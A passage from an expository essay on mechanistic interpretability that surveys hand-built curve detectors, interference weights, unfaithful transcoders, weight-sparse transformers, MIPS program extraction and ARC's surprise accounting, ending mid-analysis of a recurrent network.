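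Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this account by building a network from it. Chris Olah wrote a short program that used the account to fill in the weights of an empty network, without copying the trained weights. The network had hundreds of neurons across five layers and about 50,000 weights. One person could do this because most neurons in a family are rotated copies of each other, which reduced what he had to work out by a factor of about 50.

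They then showed drawn curves to both sets of neurons. Across a range of radii and orientations, the hand-set neurons responded much as the trained ones did. Replacing the trained neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-set ones reportedly recovered most of the network's original performance. This result is hard to judge without comparing it to the same network with its curve detectors deleted and not replaced, because a large classifier may do fairly well with ten neurons missing. The hand-set neurons also handled colours and textures less well than the trained ones.

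This is a better use of construction than just building something that does the task. Olah had to explain the trained neurons before building anything, and the construction could have shown that explanation to be inadequate. If the cruder curves and lines had played only a minor role in the trained neurons, neurons built from them alone would not have behaved like the originals. The weakness with colours and textures also suggests where the explanation is incomplete.

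The rebuilt neurons are still only an equivalent network, and a rather approximate one. They show that the mechanism Olah and colleagues described is enough to produce most of the behaviour. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this mechanism comes from its own weights, but *Zoom In* acknowledges that nobody understands the role of many smaller weights. It concludes that anything else that activates the curve detectors must be rare or have a weaker effect. That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary photographs but less reassuring to someone worried about a rare trigger.

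Later work also raised doubts about whether single neurons are the right parts to explain. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features chosen from a long list. Some of these features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations between those the neurons covered, which the original studies had missed. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) grouped features into blocks. A single block covered curves at every orientation as one continuous range, whereas the neurons and the sparse autoencoder had both divided that range into separate parts.

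The 2021 account may still be right about the neurons it described. But the requirement that a model's parts match the mechanism's assumes that we know what the mechanism's parts are, and researchers have now proposed three different answers for the curve detectors.

### Large weights that do nothing

Someone might accept all this and still doubt that reading weights is the way to explain a network. *Visualizing Weights*, which argues for reading them, describes one way it can mislead. One can estimate how a unit affects another two layers later by multiplying the weights that connect them, but this ignores the nonlinear function between the layers. Some units in InceptionV1 detect boundaries by responding to a change from fine to coarse detail in either direction. Fine detail excites such a unit for one direction and inhibits it for the other, so the multiplied weights cancel out and fine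 detail appears to have no effect.

A more general difficulty comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has numbers to store them in. For example, a network can store three features in two numbers by giving each feature its own direction in a plane, with 120 degrees between them. Reading along one feature's direction gives 1 when that feature is present, but also −½ when either of the others is. The task doesn't require these −½ connections, which are a side effect of the lack of space, but someone listing the weights would still see them.

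In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such connections in a one-layer transformer trained on real text. It has about 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, which must all be represented using the same 256 numbers at each position. They replaced the units of the feed-forward layer with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret, adding back whatever the replacement missed so that the outputs stayed the same. They then multiplied out the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every part it feeds into. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights", over a hundred times as many weights as the network has.

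They scored these weights in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises, on average, when one removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing the weight changes the network's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight *w* that raises or lowers the score of an output token, it is

½ *w*² × the average of *s*² *p*(1 − *p*),

where *s* is how active the source is and *p* is the probability that the network gives to the token. The formula shows how a large weight can do almost nothing. With *s* equal to 1, a weight of 1 on a token with a probability of one half scores 0.125. A weight of 4 on a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.000008, because other parts of the network have already ruled that token out.

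One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the network has to finish with "E" after reading "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from the same token. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top of the list and moves "E" to second place.

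In other cases, a weight's size is a good guide to whether it is helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights point to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. Across the whole network, though, Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights at every size.

Large weights are sometimes misleading because they cancel out. One feature responds strongly to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, and the weight from the line-break token itself is small. Turner and colleagues found that the position inputs arrive by two routes that nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant amount. Attention to earlier code activates the feature instead. Other blank characters attract about as much of that attention, but their strong negative weights usually keep the feature off. The weights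 yielded a satisfying explanation, but only after much checking against what the network does on real text.

Effectiveness only partly separates helpful weights from harmful ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, and the best of them were at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. Removing the least effective 70% of all the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07.

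That still leaves a great deal to explain. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Even by a stricter count, tens of millions of helpful weights remain in a network that began with 2.9 million. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving just 90% of the total helpfulness would still take 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million.

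They conclude that large weights are not inherently misleading, since they are a real part of the computation, but that reading a mechanism directly from them requires caution. They doubt that a better way of scoring weights would help much. They think it is more promising to describe the network in terms of different parts, such as groups of tokens instead of single ones, so that most of the connections between them are unnecessary. Identifying interference is "necessary but not sufficient" for reading a whole network this way.

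Their results support the objection to reading raw weights, but they are not a reason to prefer a hand-built network, which would contain neither the "utions" weight nor the compromise that produced it. They also complicate the case for reverse engineering, because both scores are averages over ordinary text. A weight that matters only on some very unusual input would look ineffective, and anyone simplifying the network would remove it. In the faulty adder, they would remove the extra unit.

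## The view that a simpler stand-in can explain the original

Turner and colleagues were left with millions of helpful connections in a network that is tiny by current standards. Nobody could take in an explanation that long, and a large language model would need a far longer one. Some researchers therefore study a simpler stand-in instead. They design it to be readable, like a hand-built network, but fit it to the numbers that one particular trained network produces.

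Researchers who build a stand-in want to learn how the original works. This requires mechanistic faithfulness, meaning that the stand-in reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original. Fitting does not guarantee this, because it only rewards the stand-in for producing matching numbers. The stand-in's value therefore depends on what connects it to the original besides matching numbers.

### Replacing a layer with a transcoder

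In 2024 several researchers introduced the transcoder, a stand-in for a feed-forward layer in a transformer. It reads the layer's input and predicts its output using a long list of features. Only a few features are active on any one input, because training penalises feature activity as well as prediction error.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) explains why replacing a layer with a simpler stand-in is useful. The features that a sparse autoencoder finds are usually spread across a large number of units, each with its own nonlinear function. To trace how one feature affects another, a researcher must either follow too many units to manage or accept an account that doesn't separate what happens on one input from what happens in general. When a transcoder replaces the layer, features affect each other linearly, so the researcher can trace their influence by multiplying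 weights.

The drawback is that the explanation now describes a substitute for the original. Olah (2025) admits in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that he did not at first appreciate how big a change this was. A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activity contains, and a description that fits will not mislead anyone about those contents. A transcoder models a computation, and it can have readable features and closely predict the layer's output while computing that output differently.

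Olah also gives the main reason to trust transcoders anyway, which is that they replace the network one step at a time. Each transcoder has to match the original's activity after a single nonlinear step. Matching intermediate steps can distinguish methods that give the same final answer. For example, to sort the list 3, 2, 1, insertion sort puts the first two numbers in order, giving 2, 3, 1, and then moves the 1 to the front. Selection sort swaps the smallest number with the first, giving 1, 2, 3 immediately. Both methods produce the same sorted list, but their lists differ after the first step. Similarly, a stand-in that must match the original after every layer has little room to use a different procedure.

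### A feature that the original does not have

A simpler stand-in can still work differently from the original, as Olah found with a layer whose workings he knew exactly. The layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the two-unit method that Liao and colleagues had expected to find.

Each number in the training data was either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovered the two units for each number almost exactly.

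Olah then repeated one data point, p, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. When p made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature. It responds to the sum of the first three numbers and adds a multiple of p to the output:

p × ReLU(λ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − b).

Here λ and b are numbers that make the feature active on p. The original layer treats p like any other input, so the transcoder had memorised something that the original had not.

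The sparsity penalty favours memorising because a faithful transcoder needs three active features to handle p, while a memorising one needs only one if the three ordinary features stay off. In Olah's experiment, the ordinary features had shifted so that they stayed off. In a simplified version that ignores negative inputs, the memorising feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) replaces ReLU(x₁), with corresponding changes for the other two numbers.

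| First three inputs | Original | Memorising stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | **0.9, 0.9, 0.9** |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | **0, 0, 0** |

The stand-in is right on p and on any input where at most one of the three numbers is above zero. If most numbers in the training data are zero, inputs that reveal its errors will be rare. Olah found that such features need both a repeated data point and a sparsity penalty, and that the product of the two determines whether they form.

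His proposed remedy is to compare how the two layers respond to small changes in the input. A layer's Jacobian at a given input lists how much each output changes when each input number changes slightly. For a ReLU layer, it is the sum over active units of each unit's output weights multiplied by its input weights, so reordering or rescaling the units doesn't change it. Near p, changing the first input number affects only the first output of the original but all three outputs of the memorising stand-in, as the third row of the table shows.

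Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss. Computing this in full would be very expensive, so Olah picks a random direction *v* and penalises

‖J_original *v* − J_transcoder *v*‖²,

which is proportional to the full penalty on average. This removed the memorising feature, although the features for the three repeated numbers remained slightly distorted.

Matching the original network's Jacobian is only a partial remedy. A transcoder can change its Jacobian through features that have large weights but biases so negative that they are barely active. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable in a real network. If a feature is spread over ten units that also serve other features, the Jacobian will include small responses from those other features, and a transcoder that reproduced them would be modelling a side effect of superposition. He asks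 readers to treat the whole note as preliminary, and only one toy example supports the remedy.

### Skipping a step

The same feature often appears in several successive layers, which makes circuits built from ordinary transcoders long and repetitive. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, addresses this with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the predicted output of that layer and every later one. For example, the prediction for the fifth layer is the sum of what features in the first five layers write to it.

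A cross-layer transcoder has to match the original after every layer, but it no longer has to compute a layer's output from that layer's own input. This weakens the argument from matching. Similarly, a sorting program might have to produce the right list after its second step but be free to compute it from the starting list, ignoring the result of the first step.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem on a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 for true or −1 for false. Its first layer has four units:

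e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1 and the other is 0; otherwise e and f are both 0. The units g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single unit, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only when a differs from b and c differs from d.

The researchers trained ordinary and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both kinds reproduced both layers perfectly. The ordinary transcoder for the second layer read e, f, g and h, as the original does. The cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. It produced every output from eight first-layer features, which worked like a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four each detected that one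 of the XORs was false and set the matching intermediate values to zero.

A simplified version of the shortcut gives the final answer as

ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b + d − c − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + d − c − 3).

Each term is 1 for exactly one of the 16 inputs, and none of them uses e, f, g or h. If the network worked this way, disconnecting the second layer from those four units would do no harm, but the real network stops giving the right answer when they are disconnected.

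The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because an active feature can write to extra layers with little or no added penalty. Some cross-layer transcoders limit only the number of active features, so writing to extra layers doesn't count against the limit. Others scale the penalty by the length of all the feature's output weights, taken as one vector. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers then incurs a penalty of √4 = 2, whereas four separate features would incur a total of 4. The researchers suggest penalizing each layer separately, but they had not tried it. Someone who had experimented with this on Qwen 3, a family of language models, told them that it made little difference to how activity was spread across layers.

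Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the evidence from these models is indirect. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2, a small Google model, nearly all the traced contributions to the predicted word came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder. With ordinary transcoders, the contributions built up steadily across layers.

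The two methods also disagreed about how Gemma 2 predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", a line from a common software licence. Ordinary transcoders pointed to general features for lists of present-tense verbs and for words about selling, plus a little memorisation. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, the model predicted "selling" instead, as it also did with a licence they had made up. They found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer circuit, which looked like pure memorisation.

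The intervention supports the first account because it changed what Gemma 2 itself predicted, but the researchers accept that some of the structure may be an artefact of the ordinary transcoders. Different groups also produced the two Gemma transcoders, so differences in training might explain part of the contrast.

### Checking a replacement model

Researchers often replace all of a network's feed-forward layers with transcoders and check whether this replacement model gives the same outputs as the original. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), one replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of tokens. The paper looked for a circuit, did not find it, and argues that this agreement rules out a poor replacement model as the reason. But agreement cannot rule this out, because the cross-layer transcoder in the Boolean experiment matched the original's outputs perfectly and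 still left out a step.

Researchers can make the stand-in match the original exactly on a single prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how they copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original's run and add a correction at each layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that these corrections absorb whatever the transcoders missed. The match would therefore be exact however bad the transcoders were. Copying the attention patterns also leaves unexplained why the network attends to one word instead of another.

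Interventions on the original model are better evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how researchers suppressed a feature that seemed to stand for Texas and activated one relating to California. The model then answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. The features came from a transcoder, but the changed answer came from the original model. This links one feature to the original model's behavior, though it does not show that the transcoder captured every step leading to the answer.

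A stand-in may also be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's own feed-forward units are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits directly through the units. If this result holds up, there is much less reason to risk using an unfaithful stand-in.

### Does the procedure matter if the outputs match?

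Readers of the cross-layer study disagreed about whether a skipped step is a fault in itself. One reader suggested testing the shortcut on inputs other than +1 and −1, arguing that faithfulness is about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two different procedures can agree on every input, including unfamiliar ones. For example, adding up y copies of x gives the same result as multiplying x by y with the method taught in school. The reader did not dispute the definition, but cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions.

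Another reader asked whether the missing step matters, since a single layer could do the task. The researcher answered that the purpose of a cross-layer transcoder is to help us learn how the original network solved the task, not to achieve perfect reconstruction.

A test on new inputs could easily miss the difference between the four-term shortcut and the original. The two agree on all 16 inputs and on every other input where a, b, c and d are between −1 and 1. Outside that range, they can differ. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 0, the original returns 1 and the shortcut returns 0.

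If the network never receives such inputs, the shortcut is enough to predict its answers. But the shortcut can mislead someone who wants to edit the network, because changing e, f, g or h never changes the shortcut's answer but can change the network's, even on ordinary inputs. So the researcher's stricter definition has practical consequences for interventions, though not for new inputs.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

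Many stand-ins fail even the reader's weaker test. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of simplifying part of a transformer. An attention head scores each position by comparing a list of numbers called a query with another called a key. The researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences, then either kept only the few directions along which they varied most or replaced each one with the centre of its nearest cluster. The simplified models were therefore based on the original's internal activity, but only on training inputs.

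The original was a two-layer transformer trained to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. Reducing each key and query in the second layer to four numbers barely changed its answers on bracket patterns from the training set. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. The simplified version seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions that the original used.

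A third simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head put all its weight on the highest-scoring position, a change that doesn't have to be fitted to a sample of data. This version matched the original on new patterns. With deeper nesting, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so someone relying on the simplified version would have overestimated the network.

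The same problem appeared in larger models that complete code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified heads agreed with the original less often in the unfamiliar languages, especially when the model had to close a bracket or repeat an earlier name. For repeated names, simplifying one head reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. More deeply nested Java caused no clear drop in agreement, so not every change of input exposes a difference.

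Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs would help in some cases. This may not be enough, because these methods discard whatever varies least, and a feature the network needs for unusual inputs can account for very little of the overall variation.

### Training a readable partner

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead train a whole transformer to be readable. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. For 20 simple Python coding tasks, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, or dense, model that predicts text equally well.

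One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, closes a quotation with the right kind of mark. An early unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found interpretations for up to 20–30% of the high-impact nonzero weights in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense ones.

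These circuits explain the sparse model, which is a separate network. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained sparse models with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Before each attention and feed-forward layer, a bridge translates the dense model's activity into the sparse model's and back. Training penalises translation errors. It also penalises hybrids, in which one model runs the first few layers and the other runs the rest, when their predictions differ from the dense model's. These hybrids resemble the third axiom of Palumbo and colleagues, which also involves a switch partway through.

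The bridges let researchers test an interpretation on the dense model. Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the value representing the type of quotation mark to what it would have been for a single mark, then translated that change into the dense model's activity. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

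This ties the stand-in to the original more closely than is usual, but Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They tested two hand-picked values in four-layer models and trained only on hybrids that switch from one model to the other once. Sparse models also take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so the team does not expect this method to fully explain the largest models. They suggest training a bridged model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception.

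Reading the sparse model itself is also difficult. To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues prune the model to the smallest set of nodes that can still do the task, with the others fixed at their average values. The pruned circuit is therefore another stand-in. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually give smaller circuits, then pruned one for a nonsense task. After a sentence opening with a man's name, the next word should be "is", and after one with a woman's name, it should be "when". About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, with "he" and "she", took about ten.

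In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. Drori pruned it on sentences that named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. When both people had the same gender, the unpruned model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of their averages, which may have caused part of the problem. Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

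### From a recurrent network to a program

A stand-in can also be an ordinary computer program. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns a trained recurrent network into Python code. It first looks for the smallest network that does a task perfectly. Then it simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, clusters its hidden states, and labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers. Finally, it searches for short formulas that give the next state and the output.

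For adding two binary numbers, the hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which MIPS read as two bits. One is the current digit of the answer and the other is the carry. If c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, the program's main steps are

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

where `a` is the answer digit, `b` is the carry and `^` means XOR. To add 3 and 1, it reads the digits 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 0, starting from the smallest place. It writes 0 and carries 1, writes 0 and carries 1 again, then writes 1. The result is 100 in binary, which is 4.

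Rewriting the weights first made some programs much easier to read. When the task was to sum the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a correct program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With the step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Michaud and colleagues had asked GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to write programs from examples of inputs and outputs, and it solved 30. A task counted as solved if the program's outputs were 100% accurate, so the score does not directly measure whether the program is faithful to the network. The stronger link between the program and the network is that MIPS derives the program's variables from the network's hidden states. One could test this link further by switching the network's state from the "carry" cluster to the "no carry" cluster and checking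 the next digit.

Many of MIPS's failures came from networks that did not fit its assumptions. Sometimes noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table that MIPS had to fit a formula to. On tasks such as finding the most common number in a list, the networks stored information in continuous quantities, which MIPS could not turn into bits or whole numbers.

When MIPS succeeds, the result can support conclusions that testing cannot. Michaud and colleagues used a program-checking tool to prove that the addition program is correct for binary numbers of any length. But the proof applies to the program, and would extend to the network only if the hidden states stayed close enough to their clusters however long the numbers became.

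## The view that an explanation must predict accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, wants to reach firm conclusions about a trained network itself, not just about a program extracted from it. ARC holds that explaining a trained network means deducing its loss or, in simple cases, its accuracy from its weights.

ARC has tried to meet this standard on some very small networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* collects networks of this kind, trained on simple tasks, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has worked hard on one with 432 weights and failed to explain it, even though its researchers can build a more accurate network for the same task by hand.

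### Deducing accuracy instead of measuring it

The usual way to estimate a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count the correct answers. This assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it avoids that assumption and is deduced from the network's structure. A mechanistic estimate can still be poor. For example, if a network has to choose between ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% from the number of positions alone.

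An example in ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how strict the rule is. Suppose we roughly estimate from the weights that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate only for the 100 inputs it had checked, so if there were a million possible inputs, it would put the average at 0.0001. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects the weights to contain a reason, and the estimator is not allowed to answer 1 until it finds that reason.

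Sampling usually works well for estimating accuracy, but it is nearly useless for very rare events, where a prediction from the weights could help. Suppose a program flags a network's output as catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once. If an analysis of the network shows that the conditions are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of all three is one in 10^18. Checking the conditions separately would take about 3 million samples, compared with about 10^18 to see all three occur together.

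One of ARC's two measures is the squared error of an estimate for a given amount of computation. The baseline is random sampling, whose expected squared error is proportional to 1/*N* after *N* runs of the network. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well with the same computation if it has suitable advice about the network's structure. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

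The conjecture rests on the idea that knowing a network's structure helps in choosing which inputs to check. Suppose a network reads 100 bits but only the first ten affect its output. Someone who knows this can check all 1,024 combinations of those ten bits and get the exact average output, while random sampling would repeat some combinations and miss others. With time for only 512 checks, knowing the structure would help much less. For this reason, ARC aims only to match sampling in the worst case. It hopes to do far better on trained networks, which should have a lot of structure.

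### Counting surprise in bits

The other standard, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a network's behaviour remains once one has the explanation. An outcome with a 1 in 2^k chance adds k bits of surprise. The total includes the surprise of anything that had to be checked for the explanation and came out right for no apparent reason, plus whatever surprise remains afterwards.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* analyzes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random but returns TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, that is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all landing heads. One can first notice that the last gate is an OR, which returns TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, and then that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. The last gate therefore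 computes "something or its opposite", which is always TRUE.

| Explanation | Bits for checks | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | **256** |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | **107.25** |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | **107.17** |
| One half negates the other | 23 | 0 | **23** |

The third row shows that a true observation may barely justify the work of finding it. The pattern of NOT gates took 15 checks to find and saved about 15 bits. It became useful only when combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates in the last row.

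ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it, because there should then be nothing left to explain. By this standard, even a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorised facts, provided no other explanation has a lower total.

The totals depend partly on judgement. Noticing an OR gate counts as one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand. It is also hard to say how many bits of optimisation training applied to a network, although the number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit.

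### Ten weights that ARC can explain

ARC has spent most of its time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Such a network reads the numbers x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, one at a time. Its hidden values *h* start at zero and change at each step according to

*h*ₜ₊₁ = ReLU(*W h*ₜ + *w x*ₜ),

where *W* holds the weights between hidden units and *w* the weights from the input. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the hidden values into one score for each position, and the highest score is the network's answer. The test sequences consist of independent draws from a standard bell curve.

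The smallest of these networks has two hidden units and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It has ten weights and gets about one sequence in 13,000 wrong. ARC first rescales the hidden units so that their input weights are +1 and −1, which leaves the function unchanged. After reading x₀, the units hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), so at most one of them is above zero. After reading x₁, they hold the following:

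| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| If x₀ is positive | ReLU(x₁ − p x₀) | ReLU(r x₀ − x₁) |
| If x₀ is negative | ReLU(x₁ − q x₀) | ReLU(s x₀ − x₁) |

Here p, q, r and s are the sizes of the four weights between hidden units. In the trained network, p and s are at most 1, while q and r are at least 1.

Each input is a point on a plane with axes x₀ and x₁. The formulas divide this plane into six wedges that meet at the origin, three for positive x₀ and three for negative x₀. In four wedges, only one unit is active. If it is the first unit, x₁ is larger and the network correctly picks position 0. If it is the second, x₀ is larger and the network correctly picks position 1.

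Mistakes can happen only in the other two wedges, where both units are active. These surround the line x₀ = x₁, on which the two numbers are equal. There the score for position 1 exceeds the score for position 0 by

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that one can work out from the weights. If they were equal, the network would always be right. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2^11, or 2,048, so the line along which the network changes its answer is slightly tilted.

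The size of the tilt gives the error rate. In each of the two wedges, the angle between the network's line and the correct one is about half of 1/2,048 radians, so the two slivers between the lines together cover 1/2,048 radians. A full circle is 2π radians, and the inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to what ARC measured by running the network. The deduction takes a few calculations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

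ARC's count of the surprise comes to about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of all ten weights and for whether each of p, q, r and s is above or below 1
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each wedge with one active unit
- 22 bits for finding a₀ and a₁ equal to within one part in 2^11 in both of the other wedges

The 4 bits seem unnecessary, because under the formulas in the table, the sizes of p, q, r and s already determine the results of those comparisons. This makes little difference to the conclusion. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation in training, because training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable claiming a full understanding.

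The analysis also shows how to build a perfect network, by setting p, q, r and s to exactly 1. Suppose the first unit has weight −1 from itself and +1 from the second, and the second has the reverse. When the network reads x₁, the first unit receives

−ReLU(x₀) + ReLU(−x₀) + x₁ = x₁ − x₀,

and the second receives x₀ − x₁. The two units therefore become ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), the same pair as in the difference network for XOR. That network added them, whereas this one subtracts them, scoring position 0 as x₁ − x₀ and position 1 as x₀ − x₁. On the sequence 3, 5 the units hold 2 and 0, the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks position 0.

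In this case the hand-built network is a good guide to the trained one, because both have two units doing the same jobs with slightly different weights. But the hand-built network never makes a mistake, so we could not learn the trained network's error rate of 1 in 13,000 from it. That rate depends on how far the trained weights are from the ideal ones.

### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. ARC could have checked its linear regions one by one, but does not regard this as an adequate explanation for a network of this depth. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for longer sequences the checks would soon take more bits than the weights contain. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the work, and produced two estimates of accuracy that need different amounts of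 computation and roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the first network.

Here too, the analysis led to a better network built by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%. The hand-built network makes so few mistakes that it can share at most one in 150 of the trained network's mistakes, so studying it would reveal almost nothing about when the trained network fails.

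The network that defeated ARC has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers, with an accuracy of 95.3%. It is too deep for checking regions, so ARC looked for units with recognisable jobs. After rescaling, two of them, numbered 2 and 4, turned out to depend on almost nothing but each other and the input. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, they change as follows when the network reads a number x:

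unit 2 ← ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)

unit 4 ← ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

If the two units sum to m before the step, they sum to m + ReLU(x − m) after it, which is the larger of m and x. The sum is therefore the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it.

Units 6 and 7 compare these values with the input:

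unit 6 ← ReLU(unit 2 − x)

unit 7 ← ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 − x)

Since ReLU(a − x) equals max(a, x) − x, unit 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number, x. Unit 2 is a step behind, so it does not yet include the number just before x. Unit 6 holds the maximum of everything except that previous number, minus x. ARC calls this a leave-one-out maximum.

Unit 1 combines all four:

unit 1 ← ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4 + unit 6 − unit 7 − x)

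The first two terms add up to the full maximum. Subtracting unit 7 from unit 6 gives the difference between the leave-one-out maximum and the full one, so the full maximum cancels and the leave-one-out maximum remains. That maximum is now one step older, so unit 1 leaves out the number that came two steps before the latest one.

For the sequence 3, 1, 5, 2, the rounded weights give these values:

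| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

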